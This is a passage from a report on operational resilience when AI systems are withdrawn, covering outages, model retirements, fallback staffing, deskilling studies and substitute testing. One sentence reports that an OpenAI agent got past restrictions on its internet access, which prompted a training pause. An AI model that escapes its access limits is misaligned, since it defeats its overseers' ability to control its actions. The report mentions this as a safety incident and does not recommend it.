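Ordinary outages are shorter still, but they come without warning and people don't know when they will end. Researchers at Singapore Management University identified eight ChatGPT outages during US stock-market hours between February and August 2023, and found that trading volume fell to roughly 10% below its average. The outages lasted from 18 minutes to four hours, according to SUFE's *Generative AI and the stock market*. Xiaoxue He's newer analysis, *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, covers only private investors, whose trading volume fell by 5.6% during outages.

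Both results suggest that some investors relied on ChatGPT within months of its launch and did not seek a replacement during outages of an hour or two. The cost to them was probably small, because an investor can usually wait a few hours to make a trade. A hospital or a payments firm would be in trouble much sooner. The drop in use indicates how many people depend on a system, but the cost of a shutdown also depends on how long their work can wait.

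*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a diary study of ten frequent users in South Korea who were asked to go without chatbots for four working days. Most were students, and the rest included a junior developer, a content creator and an English teacher. They underestimated how long their work would take, and at least one worked overtime or rearranged her schedule to keep up. Others lowered their standards; one student decided that her emails to her professor didn't need perfect English. Several put tasks off until the study was over or gave them up.

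Some participants also benefited. They understood their work better when they had to reason it through, and felt the results were more their own. Two found that colleagues or friends gave better help than the chatbot, although participants had been reluctant to ask other people because they didn't want to be a burden.

The study had ten participants and no comparison group, so it can't show how common any of this is, and it probably understates the difficulty. One participant said she would not have signed up if she'd had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and did not think she could. Everyone also knew that they could use the chatbots again after four days. Postponing work is sensible when people know how long a withdrawal will last, but after a month or two they have to find another way to do the work or drop it. The junior developer described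 himself as someone "who can't even catch a bug", and four days was too short to show whether he could learn.

### When users want the old model back

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT with almost no notice. GPT-5 was immediately available in the same app, and OpenAI considered it the better model, but many users complained. Some missed the older model's warmer manner, and others said they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

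The people who wanted GPT-4o back were attached to that particular model. A dependency register would probably have missed this, because GPT-5 could do the same tasks, which made GPT-4o easy to replace by the usual measures. The case at least partly supports the prediction in the Effective Altruism Forum post discussed earlier that emotional attachment would make AI systems hard to unplug. It also shows that a provider may reverse a withdrawal because customers are upset, even when no essential service has stopped.

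In a study of 234 university students in Singapore, habitual use of AI predicted deeper attachment over time, according to Kim (2026) in *Affective Preconditions for AI Safety*. Kim argues from this that people who use a system heavily become less able to keep it switched off, an ability the essay calls "reactivation resistance". That argument is still conjecture, because the study measured attachment but not whether anyone could tolerate a shutdown. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, found both emotional attachment and practical reliance, mixed together, in Reddit discussions of a ChatGPT outage in December 2024. People who post about an outage are likely to be those who minded it most, so the paper can show that such attachment exists but not how widespread it is.

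### Developers that rely on their own models

AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own products. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May. That figure doesn't measure how much of the company's work would stop without Claude. A 2025 survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers, cited by Hua, found that more than half could fully hand over only 0–20% of their work to Claude. People still decided what to build and checked the results. The share they could hand over may have grown since.

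Both figures can be true. An engineering team that lost Claude would still know what it was trying to build. But if people had been writing only 20% of the code, they would have to write five times as much to maintain output. They could not do that for long, so the work would probably slow sharply. The June directive caused a milder loss of access, since it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the newest models but left them the older ones.

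In September 2026, OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and other tool-using work by its most capable models after one of its agents got past the restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, so the pause had no fixed end. OpenAI's decision shows that a developer will accept some delay to its research for the sake of safety. However, a training run can be resumed later, so interrupting it is less disruptive than interrupting a service that customers need today.

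### The Pentagon's exemptions

The Pentagon's removal of Claude is the only case here in which a deployer lost a model it had built deep into essential work. The six-month deadline for removing it was part of President Donald Trump's order that the whole US government stop using Anthropic's products (Ma, 2026, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*). Two sources told CBS News that the military still used Claude in the strikes on Iran that began the next day. Anthropic received its formal designation as a supply-chain risk the following week, and another CBS News source said the document set no timeline for removing Claude.

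Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, gave the detailed instructions in a memo of 6 March. CBS News reports that the memo covered some of the military's most sensitive systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, and gave contractors 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products on defence work. The contractors' deadline was therefore about 2 September, a few days after the department's own.

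The memo also allowed exemptions in case six months was too short. Only Davies could grant them, for mission-critical work that directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative, according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). She described these as "rare and extraordinary circumstances". One week after the order, the department had already planned for keeping the model that it was calling a danger to its forces. The use of Claude that the BBC's sources reported in late September would have needed an exemption under the memo's rules.

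The government also wanted Anthropic's help during the phase-out. Trump wrote that the company had "better get their act together, and be helpful" or face civil and criminal consequences, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the two sides had discussed a "smooth transition" in case they could not agree. A deployer that removes a supplier after a dispute may still need that supplier to keep the old system running until the new one is ready, and few deployers could threaten prosecution to get that help, as the government did.

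The Pentagon set out to replace one supplier and never meant to do without AI, so it seems unfair of Kim to treat the dispute as a failed shutdown on the grounds that the military's AI system "changed providers, changed networks, and continued operating". Kim is right that the system kept operating, though, and this limits what we can learn from the case. For most of the seven months, the department kept the old model running while it brought in new ones. We know that some staff went back to searching data by hand, but not how much intelligence work was late or missed as a result, and the department has good reason to keep that secret.

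Even the Pentagon did not have to carry on without a comparable model. Neither did the developers who lost Fable 5, and the Italian ban ended before anyone had to rebuild a business around it. An organisation could face a much harder withdrawal if it lost every suitable model at once, years after the people who used to do the work had left. The 6.4% fall in Italy and the one-day switch to Opus 4.8 are poor guides to how much damage that would do.

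## Keeping the service going without the AI

An organisation that loses an AI system can keep its service running if it has a fallback, meaning another way to do the essential part of the work. Shelby observes that firms routinely cite human oversight as their protection against AI failure, but argues that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". He accepts human oversight as protection only if the firm has assigned people to the work, they can still do it without the AI, and they practise often enough to keep that ability.

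If a firm has closed its old manual process or let it deteriorate, Shelby calls the fallback fictional. The dependency is then irreducible, whatever the firm's register records. He thinks the firm should treat this discovery as seriously as any other major weakness in the service. A real fallback is also worth building even if the provider never fails, because it makes it much easier to stop a misbehaving system on purpose.

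### Setting the minimum service

A fallback seldom has to do everything the AI did. The minimum service is the part that must continue while the AI is unavailable. It turns the firm's impact tolerance into a target staff can work to, such as answering every report of a stolen card within an hour for up to three weeks. One proposal would make such a minimum a legal duty for some services.

To set the target, a firm can sort its work by how much harm a delay would cause. A customer with a stolen card may lose more money every hour, while a customer who wants a copy of last year's statement loses very little by waiting. The sorting also depends on how long the outage lasts. A question about a bill due next week can wait until tomorrow but not for ten days, so a minimum level of service that is adequate on the first day may be too low by the second week.

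### People, fixed rules or a simpler machine

People are the natural fallback for varied work that needs judgement, but a firm can't add trained people quickly. Fixed rules suit large volumes of routine work. A bank could, for example, hold every payment above a certain amount to a new recipient. The rules need upkeep, because rules last edited in the year the bank adopted AI will miss newer products and frauds. A third choice is a simpler automatic system, such as a conventional controller that holds a tank at a fixed temperature. This may be the only option when a process moves too fast for people to run. Many services will need a mixture, with rules handling the routine cases and people handling the rest.

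All of these need data, and that data may come from the AI. Suppose a customer assistant summarises each conversation, and staff have got used to reading the summaries instead of the full records. If the assistant goes down, they lose the summaries too. The firm has to make sure that staff can reach the original records through software and accounts that don't depend on the AI. They may also need an older copy of the records, because an AI system that got worse for weeks before anyone noticed could have filled the current ones with mistakes.

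Many chemical plants and power stations have a safety system with its own sensors and valves, separate from the system that runs the process. If the pressure gets too high, the safety system shuts the process down, whatever the ordinary controls are doing. When the control-systems maker Yokogawa and the materials company JSR let an AI system run part of a chemical plant for 35 days, separate safety systems still handled emergency shutdowns.

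A safety system protects people and equipment by halting the process. A plant with excellent emergency shutdowns may still have nobody who can keep it producing without the AI. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) deals with both safety and continued operation without the AI. The US cybersecurity agency wrote it with other US agencies and partners from six other countries, for organisations that use AI in the systems that control physical equipment.

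CISA advises operators to make sure any process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control. They should decide in advance how poor the AI's output has to be before they switch, and include the steps for bypassing or replacing the AI in their emergency procedures. Some equipment now comes with AI built in, so CISA also advises buyers to specify when the AI features can be turned off and to keep that control themselves. Buyers should also ask whether the product works without a constant connection to the vendor.

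The guidance warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It recommends training them to check the AI against other evidence, such as temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. This training also prepares staff to work without the AI, when they will have to rely on that other evidence alone. CISA also says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used" to make safety decisions in these settings. This is voluntary advice from security agencies, not a study of plants that have lost their AI.

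### Counting the staff

Whether a manual fallback would work depends partly on how much work staff can handle. Suppose a contact centre receives 10,000 queries a day. An AI assistant handles 8,000 and passes the other 2,000 to 40 staff, who can each answer 60 a day. Their total capacity of 2,400 is enough while the assistant is working.

If the assistant fails, all 10,000 queries a day go to the staff. The centre's chosen minimum service is to answer the 3,500 urgent ones. The staff can answer 2,400, so the centre needs 19 more people on duty to answer the other 1,100. If one in ten is usually ill or on leave, it needs about 66 trained people in total to have 59 on duty.

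Even the 2,400 is optimistic, because it assumes that staff answer only urgent queries. If they take queries in order of arrival, they will reach about a quarter of them, and only about 840 of those will be urgent. The centre therefore needs a way to sort queries without the AI. A telephone menu that puts calls about stolen cards at the front of the queue would nearly triple the number of urgent queries answered with the same staff. If the menu also let customers freeze their own cards, and this settled 1,100 urgent queries a day, the existing 40 people could handle the remaining urgent ones.

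Now suppose the assistant works well for a year. A manager notices that 34 people could answer the 2,000 queries it passes on, and cuts six jobs. Then the assistant improves and handles 9,000 queries, so the centre needs only 17 people on a normal day and cuts more jobs. Neither cut affects the service while the AI is running.

| Situation | Staff | Queries they can answer a day | Urgent queries left unanswered | Extra staff needed |
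|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 2,400 | 1,100 | 19 |
| After the first cut | 34 | 2,040 | 1,460 | 25 |
| After the second cut | 17 | 1,020 | 2,480 | 42 |

After both cuts, the centre can answer fewer than a third of its urgent queries without the AI. Its written plan may still read "staff will take over", as it did when the centre had 40 staff. Sensible managers could let this happen because they see the savings in the accounts every month but notice the gap only in an outage. A firm can guard against this by recalculating the fallback capacity before it approves any cut, and by requiring whoever proposes the cut to explain how the centre would still meet its minimum.

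The rate of 60 a day is also uncertain. It comes from staff answering the queries that the AI couldn't handle, which are probably harder than average, so they might answer the easy ones faster. But they might be slower without the AI's help, or because they are out of practice. If each person managed only 45 a day, the original 40 staff would answer 1,800 queries a day, and the centre would need 38 more staff instead of 19.

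### Do people lose the skill?

The best-known evidence that people's skills can fade when they rely on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. The clinics then used the tool on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work before and after they had got used to having help.

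Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth.

The AI may not have caused the whole fall. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested in comments published by Science Media Centre España (2025) that the heavier workload could explain the result. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they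 did not adjust for workload. Detection also fell furthest at the clinics that had been best at finding adenomas, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends. The number of advanced adenomas (the more worrying kind) found per examination hardly changed.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study. A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

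| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point, allowing for differences between patients. But the trial could have missed a real loss. For the experienced doctors, a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one, is within the margin of error. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the measure leaves out the smallest polyps, which people may be most likely to miss.

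Pedersen and colleagues, whose team includes Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the Polish study, note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had given it up. The loss may therefore be temporary. If so, staff would perform worst in the first days of an outage, and how well they had adapted a few months later would not show that a firm could cope with those first days.

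Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after their hospital adopted AI. A journal commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called that result "a reassuring signal". However, doctors gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

For a firm that has used AI for a long time, the bigger problem may be new staff who never learned the work. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment on this with 52 programmers. Most had years of experience, but none had used the code library they were given. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the full answer if asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz on the library without AI.

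The programmers with AI scored 50% on average, against 67% for the others, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which is roughly what a programmer would have to do if the AI failed halfway through a job. The AI also didn't save a significant amount of time, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to it.

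Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and identified six ways of using the assistant. In three, people kept thinking for themselves, for instance by asking for explanations or asking only about concepts, and their average scores were 65% or higher. In the other three, people relied on the AI to write or repair the code, and their average scores were below 40%. This suggests that firms could let new staff use AI and still have them learn. However, the programmers chose their own approach, so those who did well may simply have been keener to learn.

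AI doesn't always get in the way of learning. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared doctors who had trained with and without AI, and found that those who had trained with it got better results in later colonoscopies. The study covered only six doctors and used existing records. Still, a tool that marks a growth on the screen shows a trainee where to look and leaves the rest of the examination to them, while an assistant that writes the code may leave a trainee nothing to practise.

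Nobody in these studies faced an emergency. The Polish and Norwegian doctors saw scheduled patients, and the programmers took a quiz minutes after first using the library. None of them had to handle several times their usual workload, or go back to doing a job by hand after five years. The findings give an organisation good reason to worry about its staff's skills, but it has to test its own staff to get a number it can use in a plan.

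### Practising with the AI disconnected

Some fallbacks so clearly exist only on paper that a firm can spot them without a test. Perhaps nobody can name the people who would do the work, staff who joined after the AI arrived have only ever seen the AI's screen, or the firm has let the licence for the old software lapse. In Shelby's view, a senior manager who can't describe the fallback for a critical AI system has failed to take responsibility for it.

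Other faults appear only when the AI is off. A tabletop discussion can establish who makes the decision and whom to call, but it won't reveal that half the staff have forgotten their passwords to the old system, or that the customer records take four minutes to load without the AI.

The contact centre could start by sending a tenth of its urgent queries, 350 a day, to six people who work with no access to the AI. This would show whether they can still manage about 60 each and whether they have the data they need. If they struggle, colleagues can step in, and few customers will notice. But to learn whether it can find 19 extra people by the afternoon, the centre has to disconnect the AI for everyone for at least a few hours, and eventually do so on a busy day.

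A drill should begin the way a real failure would. If the trigger is a poor score on the AI's regular accuracy test, whoever is on shift needs the authority to switch to the fallback without waiting for a manager or the AI team. The firm should also set a limit at which it will end the drill and reconnect the AI, so that the drill itself doesn't cause harm.

During the drill, the centre can record how many queries staff answer, how many mistakes they make, and how long they take to reach the minimum service. Newer staff should take part, since a drill run by the most experienced people shows only that those people can still do the work. Short drills also make the plan look better than it is. Staff who skip lunch to keep up for three hours can't do that for three weeks, and by then they would also have a growing backlog of queries they had thought could wait.

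When the AI comes back, the centre can return work to it gradually. Staff can keep answering for a while and compare their answers with the AI's. This tests the AI after a fault and gives staff more practice at noticing when it is wrong.

### What it costs to keep people ready

A firm that kept enough people to do everything the AI does would lose most of what it gained from automation. The contact centre would need 167 people to answer all 10,000 queries by hand. With the assistant handling 8,000 of them, the centre needs 34 people, 133 fewer.

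But the minimum service needs only 59 people. Keeping them reverses 25 of the 133 job cuts, so the centre still keeps about 80% of the saving. The real saving would be somewhat lower because training, drills and the AI also cost money, but keeping the 59 people would still cost far less than a full human replacement.

Until they are needed, the 25 extra people can do useful work that can wait a few weeks. Some of them could check samples of the assistant's answers, which would keep them in practice and help the centre notice if the assistant got worse. The centre could also train people from other departments, provided those departments wouldn't need them during the same outage.

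Fallbacks for less critical systems cost even less. If a tool helps staff draft internal newsletters, the fallback can be to send the newsletter late.

The objection is much stronger when the minimum service is nearly the whole service. For instance, no bank could hire enough people to screen millions of payments a day. The same problem can develop gradually where AI makes a service so cheap that demand grows beyond what the old workforce could have handled. In these cases the fallback has to be automatic. A bank that keeps its old screening rules for this purpose, as Shelby suggests, should regularly run them on real payments, even though the AI normally does the job better.

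## Preparing to replace one AI system with another

Firms that build on a commercial AI model usually have to replace it within a year or two even if nothing goes wrong, because providers retire old models to free computing capacity for new ones. Developers are told the shutdown date in advance, so these retirements show how ready they are to switch, and most switch late. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public code on GitHub for changes that moved software off a retired OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model. An estimated 82% of the changes came after the shutdown date, and the median change came 39 days after it.

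In a sample checked by hand, only 40% of the late changes repaired software that had stopped working, so roughly a third of all the migrations were emergency repairs. Public code also includes many hobby projects, and a bank is probably better prepared than those, although popular projects in the study were no more likely to migrate on time than obscure ones.

Longer notice seems to help. When Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of changes were late. The figure was 13% after OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would close its Assistants API, a service for building assistants, but leaving that service meant rewriting code, which may have made developers plan earlier. For one OpenAI preview model, 97% of changes were late despite six months' notice.

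### What ties a service to one model

Developers often write a model's name directly into their code, and 94% of the migrations in Kim's study required editing it there. Migration is a small job for applications that only send prompts, with a median of six new lines of code. The median was 63 lines for agents that use tools, 155 for applications that search a store of documents, and almost 700 for fine-tuned models, which are trained further on a firm's own examples.

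A fine-tuned model is hard to replace because the extra training is lost with the old model. OpenAI retires fine-tuned versions together with the model they are based on. It is also closing its fine-tuning service and will accept no new training jobs from 6 January 2027, eight days before it shuts down GPT-4.1. A firm that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will need its original training examples to repeat the work elsewhere.

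Prompts can also stop working when the model changes. Tursio, a company whose software turns business questions into database searches, had prompts that passed all its tests on GPT-4-32k. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same prompts passed 98% of the tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally, so when a user asked for a trend "over time", it no longer put the results in date order. With rewritten prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test. The settings sent with a prompt can cause failures too. Anthropic's newer models return an error if a request changes "temperature", a common setting for how varied the answers are.

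Some of what a service needs may be stored with the provider or tied to its format. Document stores often hold each text as a list of numbers computed by one model. Another model's numbers aren't comparable, so a firm that switches models must process every document again. Saved prompts and tests may be stored in the provider's account. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close its store of reusable prompts and its testing service on 30 November, eleven days before it was due to shut down GPT-5. Customers who had left their tests there would lose them while they still needed them to compare GPT-5 with its successor.

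Staff also learn which of a model's answers to distrust, and a new model makes different mistakes. In regulated or classified work, such as the Pentagon's, somebody also has to certify the replacement.

### Making the model replaceable

A firm can loosen most of these ties by keeping control of everything except the model. Wei and Shu (2026) argue for this in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. They want armed forces to buy analysis from suppliers but own the software that routes tasks, applies limits, keeps logs and obtains human approval. They count a system as replaceable if it can change models, or run in a reduced mode, without losing its rules, its records or human authority over it.

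An organisation can convert every model's output to a common format before other software uses it. An insurer might turn each answer into a claim number, a decision, an amount and a confidence score. When it changes models, it has to rewrite only the converter. However, two models can fill in the same field differently. If the insurer automatically pays claims with a confidence score above 0.9, and the new model tends to give higher scores, more claims will be paid without review. The insurer has to test the new model and set the threshold again.

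Rules and permissions should also stay outside the vendor's model. If the insurer's own software holds every payment above £5,000 for a person to approve, that rule applies whichever model is running. If the rule exists only in a prompt, the next model may interpret it differently. Keeping the payment system's passwords in the insurer's software also means that a new model doesn't inherit all of the old one's access. But such software can only add limits, not remove those a supplier has trained into a model. Similar software would have made it easier for the Pentagon to leave Anthropic, but it would not have made Claude do work it was trained to refuse.

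The design also needs planned degraded modes for when a model is unavailable, restricted or not certified for a task. The insurer might fall back on a second model that only sorts claims, and then on fixed rules. A system that can only halt is brittle, although Wei and Shu accept that halting may be safer than carrying on unchecked.

Their paper proposes an architecture without testing it, and they withhold its internal methods as trade secrets. Kim's data offer a partial test of one element, a layer between the application and the model, and the result is discouraging. Only 3% of migrations took place in code that already had such a layer, and 70% of those were late, compared with 72% of those without one. Kim concludes that a layer makes the fix smaller, but the median fix added 20 lines with a layer and eight without, perhaps because the applications with layers were larger. A common interface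 makes a switch possible but doesn't ensure that somebody starts it on time. Kim suggests an automatic check that compares the model names in a firm's code with the providers' retirement dates and blocks new releases until somebody acts.

### Qualifying a second model

The software company Verint had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a service that answers questions for call-centre staff in about 5.3 million chats a month. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe how they narrowed down eleven candidates that had already passed the company's checks on privacy, bias, licensing and cost:

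1. They dropped two models that could not reliably produce the output format the product needed.
2. They compared the rest with the old model on correct answers and on how often each declined to answer, and dropped three that they could not confidently call better than the old one.
3. They dropped one for slow responses, which left five.
4. They checked writing style, price, and availability in each region.

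No single model was the obvious choice. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave correct answers most often, but it was expensive and available in only one of the four non-US regions listed. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model (anyone can download its trained parameters, or weights), was cheap and available in all four, but it could not process files. They chose Qwen for most of the work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for files.

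They used an AI model to score most of the answers and checked its scores against human judgements. On Verint's own test questions, they estimated that the best scorer accepted about 90% of correct answers but also 38% of wrong ones. The 38% figure is uncertain because it rests on only 14 wrong answers, but a firm that trusted such a scorer without checking it could badly overrate a candidate. They widened their margins of error to allow for this. They tested only in English, although the service runs in several languages, and they don't report how the service performed after the switch.

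The deployer should own these tests, because a provider's benchmark won't include the deployer's unusual cases. Tursio built a set of 110 questions from real customer questions, including some that earlier models had got wrong. Its engineers run a new model on this set, fix the prompts that fail and repeat until everything passes. They then run the older tests, and if any fail, they add more questions to the set.

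A second model that passed its tests a year ago may no longer work. The firm can keep it ready by sending it a small share of real requests every day, so that staff notice when an update breaks the converter. The firm also needs to rehearse a full switch, because the provider may limit how many requests an account can send, and a limit that is generous for 5% of the work may be far too low for all of it.

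### A substitute that agrees 97% of the time

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide whether to hold or release 100,000 payments a month, and a substitute would make the same decision on 97% of them. Switching would change 3,000 decisions a month.

In each of those cases, one model is right and the other is wrong, because there are only two possible answers. Say the old model is right in 95% of all cases, and reviewers find that the substitute is right in 1,800 of those cases where the models differ and wrong in 1,200. Accuracy would rise to 95.6%, but the bank would also make 1,200 mistakes a month that it doesn't make now.

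The bank then has to check what kinds of mistakes those are. Suppose each needless hold costs the bank £20 in staff time, and all 1,800 corrections prevent one. Of the new mistakes, 1,000 are needless holds and 200 release fraudulent payments averaging £2,000. The switch would save the bank £36,000 a month but cost it £420,000 a month, even though the new model is more accurate.

To find this out before switching, the bank can run both models on last month's payments without acting on the substitute's answers. It should also run the old model twice, because a model can give different answers to the same question. If the old model's two runs differ on 2% of payments, much of the 3% gap may be due to chance. People then review the changed cases without knowing which model made which decision. At five minutes each, 3,000 cases take 250 hours, or about a week for seven people.

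A random sample of 300 would be quicker, and would usually estimate the number of new mistakes to within about 160. But if the substitute makes some expensive kind of mistake ten times a month, the sample has about a one in three chance of missing it completely. Reviewing every large payment and sampling the rest is safer.

The reviewers should also check some of the 97,000 decisions on which the models agree, because comparing the two models can't reveal mistakes that both make. The old model makes 5,000 mistakes a month and the substitute corrects 1,800 of them, so both models get the other 3,200 wrong.

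Real upgrades also mix gains and losses. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 test questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. On a test of following instructions, GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4 on average but did reliably worse on 8.3% of the questions, meaning its success rate on each was at least 20 points lower. They found such losses in all nine comparisons. They chose tests on which the models sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, so the share of tasks that get worse would probably be lower in routine work.

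Some of the losses were due only to format. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 when the marking was strict about format, but almost the same when it was lenient. A converter that tolerates small format differences might therefore prevent some failures without any change to the model.

If the review goes well, the bank can move 5% of payments to the substitute and keep the old model ready to take them back. It should decide beforehand how many wrongly released payments would end the trial. The bank has to carry out both the review and the trial while the old model is still available.

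### How much notice providers give

OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can act faster for safety or compliance reasons. On 14 October 2026, it gave three months' notice instead of six that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, and its notice gives no reason for the shorter period. OpenAI may also retire a model without recommending a replacement, as it did with its Sora 2 video models in September 2026.

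Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model is retired, and lists the earliest date each current model could be retired. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host, so a model may be retired earlier or later there. Microsoft sets the retirement date of a generally available model on its own cloud at 18 months after launch, but it can retire a model earlier in an emergency.

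Anthropic's minimum notice of sixty days may be too short. If a firm needs three weeks for testing, two for fixing prompts, four for certification and four for a gradual switch, the change takes 13 weeks, or 91 days. The firm would have to start a month before that notice arrived. The same change would finish one day before GPT-4.1 shuts down. The firm should plan from the earliest possible retirement date instead of waiting for the announcement.

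Anthropic has also promised, in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of those in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It will interview each model before retiring it and record the model's preferences, but it does not promise to act on them. Its reasons include users' attachment to old models, the value of those models for research, and the possibility that models have interests of their own.

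These commitments mean that Anthropic could bring an old model back, but they give customers no right to use it. Anthropic did keep Claude Opus 3 available to paying subscribers, and to developers on request, after retiring it in January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic isn't promising this for every model, because the cost rises with each one it keeps running. A business therefore can't rely on preservation to regain access to an old version.

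### Exit plans and escrow

A firm needs an exit plan for the day it leaves a provider, whether or not the law requires one. The plan should cover:

- what would trigger the exit, and who can order it
- which substitute the firm has tested, when it last did so, and how long the switch took
- which prompts, tests, logs and training examples the firm must retrieve, and in what format
- how long the provider must keep the old system running, what help it must give, and when it must delete the firm's data
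- who cancels the old system's access to the firm's accounts
- how to return to the old system if the new one fails, and until what date that is possible.

The provider's duties have to be in the contract from the start, because a firm has little bargaining power once it announces that it is leaving.

A contract can also provide for escrow, in which a neutral third party holds a copy of the software and releases it if, for example, the supplier goes bankrupt. Escrow is most useful for a small vendor's product, where the code, prompts and settings may be enough to keep the service going. If the product sends its requests to another company's model, the firm will also need its own contract for that model. Escrow would be much less practical for a large model's weights. The provider is unlikely to agree to it, and the firm would need suitable hardware, software to run the model, and engineers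 who can operate both. An escrowed copy of any kind shouldn't count as a fallback until someone has run it.

### Choosing between substitutes

Most developers stay with their current provider. Among the migrations in Kim's study that named a new model, only 8% switched to another company, and a further 16% added a second provider. Staying is usually the easiest option, but it leaves the firm just as dependent on that provider.

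| Substitute | Cost | Capability | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vendor's model | Two sets of prompts and tests to maintain, and perhaps a fee for reserved capacity | Can match or beat the original | Survives the loss of the first provider, but may use the same cloud |
| A self-hosted open-weight model | Hardware and engineers, even while the model is idle | Often weaker than the best commercial models, but may be good enough for a narrow task | No provider can retire it, but the firm must keep it running and secure |
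| An older version of the same model | Little extra work while the provider still offers it | Weaker, but familiar and already tested | Protects against a bad update, but not against losing the provider |

Keeping an older version available is the best protection against a faulty upgrade, because the firm can go back to it within minutes. A second vendor also makes sense for a critical service. Self-hosting is worth the expense mainly when the firm must be able to keep operating without any outside provider, or when the task is simple enough for a small model. Verint's experience suggests that such tasks are more common than firms might expect. Qwen3-32B scored about ten percentage points higher on Verint's own test questions than the commercial model it replaced. But Verint had also ruled out other models because dedicated hosting outside the United States would have cost too much.

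### When both suppliers fail together

Two suppliers protect a firm only if they fail at different times. Suppose each is unavailable for 1% of the year, or about 88 hours. If their failures are unrelated, both will be down at the same time for less than an hour a year. If a tenth of each supplier's downtime has a cause that affects both at the same time, that rises to more than nine hours.

A shared cloud is one such cause. If a firm buys Claude and Amazon's Nova through the same Amazon account, a fault in that cloud or a suspended account would cut off both models. So would a failure of the login system that the firm's staff use to reach them. The firm can find these shared dependencies by recording each model's cloud region, login system and data sources in its dependency register.

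Shared flaws are harder to see. Two models from different companies can have the same weaknesses if they were trained on similar data. In the bank example, both models got the same 3,200 payments wrong. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the models would have had only about 220 in common. A fraudster who learns how to get a payment past the old model might well get one past its substitute the same way.

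One government order can also cut off several suppliers at once. The US order of June 2026 spared Anthropic's older models, but if an order barred foreign customers from every advanced American model, a British bank with two American suppliers would lose both, however different their technology. A model from another country, or an open-weight model already running on the bank's own machines, would probably keep working. Neither would help if the bank's own government banned them.

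## Stopping a running system safely

An organisation with a working fallback and a tested substitute can manage without its AI system, but it still has to stop the running system, often in the middle of a task. Stopping it carelessly can do more damage than the fault that prompted the shutdown.

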